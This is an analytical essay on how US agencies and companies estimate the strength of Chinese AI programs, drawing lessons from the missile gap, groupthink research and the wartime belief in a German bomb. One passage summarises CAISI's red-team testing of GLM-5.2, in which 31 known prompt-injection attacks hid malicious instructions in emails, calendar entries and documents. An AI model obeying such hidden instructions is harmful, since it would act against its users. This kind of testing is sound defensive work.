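Congress may soon ask the agencies to do more. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would require the director to analyze the risks of an AI export license at least 90 days before the Commerce Department granted it. Each analysis would require working out what the technology would let the buyer do. The House version would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

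### A competent test: GLM-5.2

The best public evidence of competence is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, published the model in June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment about a month later. CAISI's testers downloaded the model and ran it on servers they rented, so Z.ai could not adjust the model's behavior during the tests. As with V4, they checked their setup against Z.ai's published scores, this time on two tests.

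Such details can change the result. On the mathematics tests, CAISI's staff used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. Less careful testers would have underestimated the model and might not have noticed.

Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model on standard coding tests and placed its ability roughly between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI largely accepted the first claim but disputed the second. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished software test, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 was also well behind the older Opus 4.6.

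The testers also reported results that favored the Chinese model. They tried to hijack it with 31 publicly known attacks, which hide malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and all of them failed. It was also less willing than other Chinese models to answer sensitive questions about biology, though more willing than American ones. An agency trying only to make Chinese AI look bad would probably have left these findings out.

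But the assessment covers only what GLM-5.2 can do and how well it resists misuse. Apart from a few lines on Z.ai's history and finances, CAISI did not examine the company, its chips or its plans. What a model can do is the easiest to check of the four judgments that make up an estimate of a rival program, and Z.ai had made it easier by publishing the model.

### CAISI's troubles in 2026

CAISI's leadership was much less steady than its testing. In April 2026 its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the job after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary to ask why.

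Khanna also asked why CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had told it to study Chinese models' "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points" and publish the results where appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and some of his other charges, including that someone had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, came from press reports. But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, supports much of his account. By then CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

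CAISI may still be testing models in secret, in which case officials could know as much as before. But outside researchers can no longer check its methods, which matters because a poor choice of tests can change the apparent gap between two countries by months.

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. If an experienced AI engineer costs $500,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 20 engineers and no computers. CAISI used the British institute's testing software, Inspect, for two of its GLM-5.2 tests, and the two bodies tested Kimi K3 together. This cooperation gives the US government a partial check on CAISI's work, since the British institute can object to a method or conclusion before publication.

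Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize its funding. Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of the center. By October the administration had renamed it CAISSI, to include Trump's preferred term, "Super Intelligence." Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director.

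Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money, and both could happen. For estimates of Chinese AI, the main danger is that testers will learn which answer the White House wants before they finish testing.

### What China's assessors can see

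Outsiders know far less about how Beijing evaluates American AI. In 2025 Chinese universities, laboratories and research institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, a rough counterpart to CAISI and the British institute. Its members publish research on AI risks, but outsiders can't tell how much they contribute to the leadership's view of the United States.

Chinese testers face an obstacle that CAISI did not face with GLM-5.2. American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so a tester in Beijing has to send questions through a service that the developer controls. The developer can block the account or refuse the most revealing questions. But American companies also publish long reports on their models' abilities and risks, and executives and former officials discuss them openly.

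Espionage could fill some of the gaps. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) covers a July hearing at which Frank Cilluffo, a former White House official, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies." H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said American efforts to stop such spying had "lagged way behind," partly because of the long focus on terrorism after 2001. If he is right, Beijing may know more about unreleased American models than its public research suggests. But it would still need experts to interpret stolen documents, and there is no public evidence of how good its experts are.

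### Did the agencies miss DeepSeek?

The surprise over DeepSeek's R1 is the most commonly cited evidence that American agencies are weak at judging foreign AI programs. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion piece, notes that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as the fall of 2024, so part of the government knew about the company. The article infers that the agencies had not told policymakers what DeepSeek's progress might mean. That may be right, but any warnings would probably have been classified, and officials sometimes forget or ignore them.

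The piece lists signs that analysts could have noticed. Chinese newspapers had praised DeepSeek in 2023 and described its large office and its pursuit of AGI. Its home city, Hangzhou, offered AI developers up to $34 million a year in vouchers for computing power. Most of these signs do not pass Heuer's test for hindsight, because an ambitious start-up with a large office in a city that subsidizes AI might just as easily have failed.

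High-Flyer's 10,000 A100 chips were much better evidence. Only four other Chinese companies had as many, so an analyst who understood what such chips could do would have had a list of five companies to watch. That analyst still could not have predicted when R1 would come out or how good it would be, but would have been less surprised that it came from DeepSeek. Private analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek several times before R1.

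The Cipher Brief's contributors think the agencies still devote most of their resources to traditional threats. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Intelligence Community* urged him to make foreign technology a top priority for collection and analysis.

### Learning from the companies being compared

According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI had also told officials before R1, including some at the National Security Council and the Energy Department, that it estimated its lead at four to six months. Nobody has shown that officials relied on this briefing alone.

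Officials would have found it hard to manage without OpenAI's help, because only the company knew how good its unreleased model was. But OpenAI could not see its competitors' unreleased work and had no special access to information about Chinese models, so its estimate of its lead was partly a guess.

Companies also have interests in what officials believe. The Decoder compared what three of them told the government after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI wrote that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing," and Anthropic called for immediate regulatory action. Google concentrated on copyright and on the harm that export rules might do to American cloud companies, and did not mention DeepSeek. An official who read only one of these submissions would have judged DeepSeek's importance differently depending on which one it was.

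Some claims are almost impossible to check without help from the company that makes them. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had stolen OpenAI's intellectual property to train its own models, as FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) describes. The charge may well be true, but the best evidence would be OpenAI's records of who had used its models and how, so the committee would have to get much of the proof from OpenAI.

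Rules on contact with industry make this dependence worse. The Cipher Brief's contributors write that intelligence analysts must clear "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before approaching American companies, because their agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection. Executives, meanwhile, can ask for a meeting at the White House, so the analysts best able to question a company's estimate may never hear it. Agencies could ask several companies the same question separately, record their answers and score them later. OpenAI's estimate would have scored well on timing, but a written answer might also have exposed its assumption that another American company would catch up first.

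### How an agency's structure shapes its conclusions

Yarhi-Milo's research suggests that even well-informed agencies may rely on the wrong evidence. She studied British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s. Leaders drew heavily on personal impressions, such as those Ronald Reagan formed in meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence agencies inferred intentions mostly from weapons and forces, because they had the staff and training to count these.

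If her finding carries over to AI, different offices could draw different conclusions about Beijing's aims from what each of them counts.

| What an office counts | What it may conclude |
|---|---|
| **Chips and data centers** | Beijing is preparing one enormous training run |
| **Scores of published models** | Beijing wants to overtake the best American models |
| **Thefts and covert copying** | Chinese companies can only imitate |
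| **Army contracts** | Beijing wants AI mainly for war |

None of these offices would notice if Beijing mainly wanted better hospitals and factories. Nobody has tested Yarhi-Milo's argument on AI. Her cases concern armies, and the size of an army is better evidence of what a state can do than the size of a data center is.

In *The Nuclear Spies*, the historian Vince Houghton argues that American intelligence succeeded against the German atomic program because General Leslie Groves controlled all the intelligence work on it, and failed against the Soviet program because several agencies shared the work after the war and coordinated it badly. On July 1, 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union could not build a bomb before mid-1951. The first Soviet test came eight weeks later.

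All three reviewers in the roundtable that Jackson and colleagues published reject Houghton's organizational explanation. Timothy McDonnell points out that Americans became confident that Germany had no bomb only after the Allied invasion let them question its scientists and inspect its laboratories. They had no such access to the Soviet Union. With only two cases that differ so much in access, Houghton can't isolate the effect of organization.

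The reviewers also argue that central control can do harm. Joshua Rovner suggests that Groves's unit had trouble accepting evidence against a German bomb because it existed to look for one. British codebreakers and other agencies with broader duties may have judged Germany better. Nancy Gallagher thinks the Soviet surprise may have come from too much control rather than too little, because Groves and others upheld a mistaken consensus that Soviet science was slow. She thinks this consensus helped them argue for competing with Moscow.

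The US government is now centralizing its work on AI. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that the new group also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Houghton's argument would support this change, since a single group could combine chip counts, test results and secret reports that now sit in different agencies. The reviewers' objections suggest that the group may settle on one view of China too early, and that it can't make up for a lack of access. CAISI evaluated GLM-5.2 well largely because Z.ai gave everyone access to it.

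Gallagher and Rovner blame the Soviet failure mostly on the exclusion of outside scientists after 1945. In AI, by contrast, most leading experts have never worked for the government. Rovner doubts that reorganization helps much and prefers informal programs that teach intelligence officers about science. The Senate intelligence bill includes a similar program, a fellowship that would send officers to work at technology companies and then bring them back. A fellow who spent a year at OpenAI would learn to check a training report, but might also adopt OpenAI's opinion of the Chinese.

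## Who gains when a rival's AI looks stronger or weaker?

An intelligence officer who spent a year at OpenAI might come back with the company's view of Chinese AI, which suits the company's interests. OpenAI wants government help building data centers, and officials are more likely to give it if they think China is close behind. That view may still be right, but much of what U.S. officials hear about Chinese AI comes from people with something to gain, and their interests can distort estimates even if nobody lies.

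### How honest estimates become biased

An agency's interests can influence which question it asks about a rival. For most of the late 1950s, American officials told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, not how many it probably would. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Defense Department switched to probable numbers only in January 1960. Both questions have honest answers, but the estimate of what a rival could do is larger, so an agency that wants money for its own missiles has a reason to ask for that one.

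Promotion can bias an agency's estimates even if every analyst is careful. Suppose nine analysts estimate how many advanced chips a Chinese company owns. Their estimates run from 60,000 to 140,000 in steps of 10,000, and the average, 100,000, is correct. If the agency promotes the three analysts with the highest estimates, perhaps because their reports seemed most urgent, the average among its senior analysts will be 130,000, even though no analyst has changed an estimate.

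Blame has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst must give a single figure for a rival's chips, and expects nine times as much blame for each chip missed as for each chip wrongly counted. Raising the figure by one chip helps if the truth is higher and hurts if it is lower. The analyst's expected blame is lowest where

9 × (chance that the truth is higher) = 1 × (chance that the truth is lower).

The chances that the truth is higher or lower than the estimate add up to 1, so the chance that it is higher must be 10 percent. The analyst therefore reports the 90th percentile. The analyst isn't lying if nobody specified that they wanted the most likely number.

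Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reprints a CIA history that shows how unwelcome a lower estimate could be. In January 1960, after the agencies had reduced their forecast of Soviet missiles, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know "why the yardstick for measuring this threat was changed." The new forecast was still far too high, but CIA director Allen Dulles then faced hours of hostile questions about it.

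### The missile gap

The fear of a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) lasted from 1957 to 1961 and grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. In July 1955, American attachés counted 28 Bison bombers flying over Moscow. Air Force Intelligence assumed the Soviet Union had about twice as many, and the official estimate for 1956 predicted it could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years.

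The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, writes that CIA economists studied the planes' tail numbers and concluded that the factory built Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force assumed. The Air Force defended its figure, which helped justify a large American bomber fleet and a bigger share of the defense budget. Army Intelligence sided with the CIA. Garthoff reports that the Soviet Union never had more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 tankers.

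In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an ICBM and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By Kaplan's account, Air Force Intelligence then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number 500. That December, an official estimate projected up to 500 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961. The CIA agreed at first, but by 1960 the agencies disagreed.

The estimates largely matched each agency's budget interests. The Air Force was asking for a huge missile program and gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and gave the lowest. The CIA had no weapons to buy and its figures fell in between, but Kaplan thinks its analysts had their own ambition to break into a field that the military services controlled.

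The forecasts below are for launchers ready to fire. They come mainly from three declassified documents: the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). For 1961, the CIA column gives the agencies' main joint estimate.

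| Date of forecast | Forecast for | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **August 1960** | Mid-1961 | 50 | 150 | 200 | 4 |
| **August 1960** | Mid-1963 | 200 | 400 | 700 | 91 |
| **June 1961** | Mid-1963 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 550 | 91 |
| **September 1961** | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 250 | 91 |

Contractors and politicians joined the dispute. Thomas Lanphier worked for Convair, which made the Atlas, the first American ICBM. In August 1958 he went with Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, to tell Dulles that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. The CIA had counted six. A larger Soviet program would have made a large order for Convair's missiles more likely.

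The Air Force also had a list of suspected launch sites that it had not fully shared. In early 1960 an interagency committee chaired by an Air Force colonel formally asked for the list. A working group then checked about 95 locations and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range.

Satellite photographs ended the argument in the summer of 1961, with help from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain. In September the agencies cut their estimate of the number of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. Analysts later established that there had been four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, following a memoir by the former nuclear adviser Daniel Ellsberg, attributes the figure of four to the 1961 estimate itself.

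The episode was expensive and harmful. After the Soviet successes of 1957, Washington started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programs at once. Some of that spending would probably have happened anyway, because Sputnik was a real achievement. Washington also sent Francis Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane over suspected launch sites on May 1, 1960, to look for missiles that analysts expected but had not found. The Soviet Union shot it down, and the flights stopped just when analysts most needed the photographs. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American buildup also hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning.

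### How much of the error came from interests?

Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous." The Soviet Union had tested an ICBM, so in early 1958 analysts could reasonably expect it to build many. Soviet secrecy was tight, American planes had photographed only part of the country, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs. Analysts also didn't know that Moscow had decided to deploy only a handful of its bulky first missiles and wait for a better one.

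This defense gets weaker over time. By 1960, CIA analysts had calculated that deploying 500 missiles on the predicted schedule could take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had found signs of such an effort. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that rejecting this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation." There had also been a long pause in Soviet ICBM tests in 1958 and 1959. The CIA, Army and Navy thought the missile had problems, but the Air Force concluded that it worked and was already being deployed.

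Interests seem to explain only part of the error. In August 1960 the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was 50 times too high. The Army and Navy's was 12.5 times too high, although their interests favored a low number. The Air Force's figure was four times theirs, so the error that all three services shared was larger than the difference between them. For mid-1963, the shared error was a factor of 2.2, smaller than the 3.5-fold difference between the services.

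The State Department's intelligence bureau did not buy missiles, yet Garthoff notes that its estimates were nearly as high as the Air Force's. British analysts, who had much the same raw intelligence and no stake in the American budget, made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs. But their estimates of shorter-range missiles were poor for most of the period, so having no stake in the budget didn't make them reliable in general.

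Wohlstetter (1974) argued that Americans had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, which he said had fed a myth that they always overestimated Soviet forces. Even the missile-gap estimates were too low for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States. In 1960, analysts expected the Soviet Union to level off at about 250 launchers for these missiles, but it eventually had 709. Garthoff attributes this to mirror imaging, meaning that American planners cared most about intercontinental weapons and assumed that Moscow did too.

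The Arms Control Association thinks the Air Force and the Democrats both benefited from high estimates and together fueled public alarm, but cautions that it is difficult to draw definitive conclusions about their motives.

### Who gains from estimates of Chinese AI?

Many groups today have an interest in Chinese AI looking stronger in some respects and weaker in others. The table lists plausible motives, whose effects have not been proven.

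| | Gains if China looks strong | Gains if China looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| **American AI developers** | Public support for data centers, and lighter rules | Investors and customers see a secure lead |
| **Defense contractors** | More orders for military AI | Little |
| **Nvidia** | Controls look pointless if Chinese chips are good | Chip sales look harmless if Chinese military AI is poor |
| **Supporters of export controls** | The controls look necessary | The controls look effective |
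| **Chinese AI companies** | Investors, customers and recruits | Less risk of new American restrictions |
| **Chinese ministries** | Prestige, and credit for past spending | A case for more money to catch up |

The best-known American case comes from a New Yorker report, as recounted by Transformer. Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

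Altman may have believed what he said. China did publish a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but that is not a crash program to build AGI, and hardly any public evidence of such a program has appeared since. That lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt his claim than his interest in making it.

Altman also told Fox Business in late 2024 that the United States needed the best AI infrastructure in the world to lead in AI, and that Donald Trump would be "very good at that" (Fortune, 2024).

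In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House suggestions for the AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in the document and invoked it in every policy proposal. The proposals included faster data center construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. OpenAI was about right that the American lead was narrow, but that doesn't show that changing copyright law would widen it.

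Other companies have used China to argue against regulation. When senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI." The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they thought would help China win.

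Defense contractors want orders more than lighter rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though nobody has shown that such testimony caused the increase.

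Whether Wang's claim is accurate depends on what he counted. If he meant all spending, the claim is hard to reconcile with private investment, which was 23 times as high in the United States in 2025, even though that figure omits much Chinese spending. If he meant only government or military spending, he could have been right, but outsiders would have had to guess at much of the Chinese total. An official who remembered only "three times" could easily apply it to the whole industry.

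Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, has called export controls "misguided" and said that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world." David Sacks, who held similar views, argued that letting Chinese AI run on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own chips.

Later evidence supports part of that argument. DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips, so Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia do turn to domestic suppliers. But Epoch AI's figures suggest those suppliers will remain far behind for years, which weakens the claim that controls achieve nothing. Nvidia would profit from looser controls in either case, so an official can't use its financial interest to judge which part of the argument is right.

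Supporters of export controls have to show both that China is dangerous enough to need restraining and that the controls work. Dario Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first, and he also said after DeepSeek released R1 that the controls were working. Both statements can be true, but almost any news about Chinese AI would support one or the other, and his company, Anthropic, competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back.

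A rival can also have reasons to mislead. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev told his son that he exaggerated the number of Soviet missiles because what mattered was "that Americans believed in our power." Chinese companies have more mixed motives, since a founder who tells investors that AGI is near may raise more money but also attract American sanctions. A ministry that wants funds for chips has reason to stress how far China trails, while a local government that has already spent heavily has reason to report success. Chinese subsidies for filing patents show that such incentives can distort the statistics that foreigners rely on.

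### Companies as witnesses, suppliers and the subject of policy

Contractors advised the government on foreign threats long before AI. According to the Arms Control Association, Washington often judges a foreign missile defense by hiring firms that could win the contracts to counter it. Convair, for example, supplied missiles, and Lanphier acted as an informal witness. But the government could count Soviet launchers without Convair's help, and Dulles's staff had their own data on Soviet tests.

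Officials would find it hard to assess a rival's AI without help from AI companies, which have a stake in the result. OpenAI briefs officials on the competition, sells AI that it wants agencies to use, and would have to obey any rules that follow. Officials also compare China's models with OpenAI's, so a claim about China's position is partly a claim about OpenAI's own products. The company gains if investors think its lead is large and if officials think the lead is in danger. It can serve both interests without lying, for example by stressing its best products to investors and its competitors' fastest progress to officials.

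Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies use the idea of an arms race to loosen safety standards for military systems. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide how much risk to accept.

Starr's principle applies even if the companies are right about China, because a close race doesn't entitle them to decide how unreliable a weapon may be. Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they call the arms-race comparison largely unfounded. They rely mainly on AI's poor record in military use and on the fact that AI is not itself a weapon, but neither point shows how far behind Chinese developers are.

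When officials estimate a rival's strength, they could ask companies for test results, chip counts and records of attempted theft, and leave the overall judgment to government analysts who don't work for those companies. The analysts would still need to be able to tell when a company has left something out.

### Does an interest show that a claim is wrong?

An interested party may well be right, but its unsupported claim can be nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose a company seeking subsidies has a 95 percent chance of saying that China is close behind if that is true, and a 90 percent chance if it is false. An official who initially put the probability that China is close behind at 50 percent should raise it to only about 51 percent after hearing the claim. If the company instead says that China is not close, the official should lower it to about 33 percent, because the company is twice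 as likely to say so when it is true. Evidence that others can check, such as a repeatable test, should count for as much as it would from anyone else, as long as the company hasn't selected it.

People can also acquire a stake in a view because they already believe it. After calling for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. According to Transformer, the fund is worth over $1.5 billion. The investments suggest that he believes his forecast, but they also give him a financial reason not to change his mind.

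People who write about these interests may also have a stake in the debate. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the center where the article's author works. The foundation has funded CSET and RAND, whose research informs much of the debate on Chinese AI. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links to Anthropic. Transformer discloses this, and its article questions the influence of Anthropic and of groups the foundation has funded, which makes it more credible on that subject.

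The same caution applies to histories of the missile gap. The CIA published both Garthoff's chapter and the collection by Bird and Bird, who spent their careers at the agency and give it much of the credit for solving the problem. The Arms Control Association has reason to favor stories about needless arms races. Readers can check the main figures against the declassified estimates.

Opposed interests can help expose errors, but they don't guarantee an accurate estimate. Nvidia and Anthropic want different chip policies, so each has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case. In the missile gap dispute, agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate, and all of its ICBM forecasts were still too high. The three forecasts for mid-1961 averaged about 133 Soviet launchers, when there were four. The dispute ended only when satellites produced evidence that didn't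 depend on anyone's assumptions about Soviet aims.

A single convenient mistake doesn't prove that an interest distorted a judgment. A long record of errors that favored the assessor would be stronger evidence, if disinterested people with the same information made such errors less often. Another sign would be a company telling officials that China was only months behind and, in the same week, telling investors that it had no serious Chinese competitor.

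A claim that changes when the speaker's interests change is also suspicious, unless new evidence explains the change. Two years before Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competition, he went jogging in Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. But Beijing published its AI plan between the two events, so he could have had an honest reason to speak differently about China.

The most direct evidence that an agency knowingly exaggerated would be private records that contradict its public claims. The declassified documents don't show this for the Air Force, whose figures in secret estimates were much higher than those of the other services. That suggests its analysts believed their numbers, though the people who read those estimates included some who influenced the Air Force's budget.

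## Can a small circle of experts mislead itself about a race?

People can convince one another that a rival is racing even when none of them stands to gain from the idea. One explanation is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1971. In a cohesive group that values agreement, members suppress their doubts. The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests, and experts can also come to share a mistake without anyone suppressing a doubt.

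### What Janis proposed

Janis had in mind small groups making decisions under great stress, such as whether to go to war. Aldag (2022) explains in *Groupthink* that Janis considered a close-knit group necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. Groupthink became more likely if the group had little contact with outsiders, its leader pushed a favored option, it had no set method for weighing choices, or its members had similar backgrounds and beliefs. Stress also raised the risk, especially when members saw little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan.

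Members of such a group feel invulnerable and morally right. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep quiet about their own doubts and press dissenters to conform, so everyone seems to agree. Some act as "mindguards" who shield the others from unwelcome information. Janis predicted that the group would consider few options, ignore new evidence of risk, make little use of experts and prepare no backup plan.

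Janis held that an investigator should diagnose groupthink only after finding nearly all of its symptoms, along with the conditions that lead to it and the failures in decision-making that follow. Aldag complains that people now apply the word to whatever happened before a bad decision, which makes the theory true by definition.

### How the theory has fared

Janis built his theory from American disasters such as Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which he contrasted with successes such as the Marshall Plan. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes the most ambitious test on historical cases, which Philip Tetlock and colleagues published in 1992. They compared ten decisions with a model of groupthink and agreed with Janis about all seven he had classified. But they found that groupthink depended mainly on faults in organization and procedure, and hardly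 at all on how close-knit the group was. They also relied on historians who knew how each decision had turned out, so hindsight may have influenced the results.

Case studies leave a lot of room for judgment. One researcher found that President Nixon's advisers were not close-knit during the Watergate cover-up. Janis replied that the real decision-making group had five members, not twelve.

Laboratory results are worse for the theory. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions on people role-playing a decision. Two held, seven effects were significant in the opposite direction, and the other 14 were not significant. An earlier experiment, in another paper called *Groupthink*, gave Janis more support. Close-knit groups without good procedures tended to make the poorest decisions, though moderately close-knit groups made the best. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) called the evidence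 "at best, mixed." In *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Rose (2011) found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables.

Role-players don't feel the stress of a real crisis, so these experiments can't refute a theory about such crises. But the experiments give little reason to treat closeness among advisers as a warning sign. A reanalysis of Janis's own cases found that the best predictors of groupthink were the group's isolation, a leader who promoted one option, and members with similar backgrounds.

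### Do groups cancel out individual biases?

*Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) tested whether groups correct three biases that make conflict more likely. People take more risks when they are losing, assume that others intended the harm they caused, and think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. In three large experiments, groups showed these biases as much as individuals did. Giving the group a leader made no significant difference, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. Kertzer adds in the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022) that groups sometimes seem to make worse decisions.

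Group discussion can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares. Suppose nine analysts estimate the chance that a rival is racing for AGI. Each estimate is 20 percentage points too high for the same reason, and also has a random error of typically about 15 points. Averaging the estimates cuts the random error to about 15 / √9 = 5 points but leaves the shared error at 20. Because the average varies less than any single estimate, people may trust it more than they should.

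Kertzer and colleagues ran their experiments online. A real cabinet has staff, secret reports and more time, so it might do better or worse.

### How experts can agree without groupthink

An institution may hire mostly people who already hold a certain view, or many authors may rely on one source. Both can look like groupthink from outside, but they leave different evidence.

| Cause of agreement | What happens | What an investigator would find |
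|---|---|---|
| **Groupthink** | Members with doubts keep quiet | Private notes show more doubt than the minutes of meetings |
| **Like-minded recruitment** | Few doubters join | Members held the view before they arrived |
| **Repeated citation** | Reports copy one another | Footnotes lead back to one document |

Recruitment can produce a large majority without any pressure to conform. Suppose 300 of 1,000 qualified specialists think AGI is near. A foundation worried about AGI hires half of those 300 but only a tenth of the other 700. It ends up with 150 believers and 70 doubters, so 68 percent of its staff hold a view that only 30 percent of the specialists share.

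Repeated citation can distort an estimate even more. Suppose an official sees a 20 percent chance that a rival has a crash program to build AGI, which means odds of 1:4. The official then reads five reports of such a program. Each report, taken alone, is twice as likely to appear if the program exists. If the reports are independent, the official should double the odds five times:

1:4 × 2⁵ = 32:4 = 8:1, or about 89 percent.

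If all five reports rest on one intercepted message, the official should double the odds only once, to 2:4, or about 33 percent. Two independent sources would justify doubling them twice, to 4:4, or 50 percent.

When several reports make the same claim, an official needs to know where each one got it. Secrecy makes this harder, because when an agency hides a source to protect it, the official can't see that another agency used the same one. Repetition makes a claim more credible only if the later authors checked the original evidence or added their own.

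### The belief in a German bomb

Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb were Jewish refugees who feared that Hitler would get one first. Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* (2022) tells their story as a warning to people who work on AI. The fear was reasonable, because German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939, he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt.

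In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. By then, German experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed the workers and raw materials. The Americans didn't know about the decision and had little chance of confirming it before the Allied invasion of Europe.

In the fall of 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague that there was no German program to deter. He resigned from the Manhattan Project, the only scientist to do so. According to Belfield, who draws on Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, officials threatened to deport Rotblat if he told the others why. In July 1945, Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking that the bomb be used only if Japan had refused to surrender. Belfield writes that Secretary of State James Byrnes kept the petition from President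 Truman.

Byrnes's role resembles that of Janis's mindguards. But the scientists who signed the petition had not suppressed their doubts, so groupthink is at best a partial explanation.

Readers challenged Belfield on several points. One noted that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information as Rotblat. If so, secrecy doesn't fully explain why they stayed. People who had spent years on the bomb may have found it hard to stop, and the war with Japan gave them another reason to go on.

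Another reader said the essay showed hindsight bias, since even a modest chance of a Nazi bomb could justify the project. Belfield agreed that the decisions from 1939 to 1942 were defensible. A third reader objected that he had focused on false races and said little about the opposite error, such as the American belief that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to measure which error was more common.

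These objections are convincing about the decision to start, but continuing after 1944 is harder to defend as a response to Germany. The scientists could have agreed at the start when to recheck whether Germany was racing and what evidence would make them stop.

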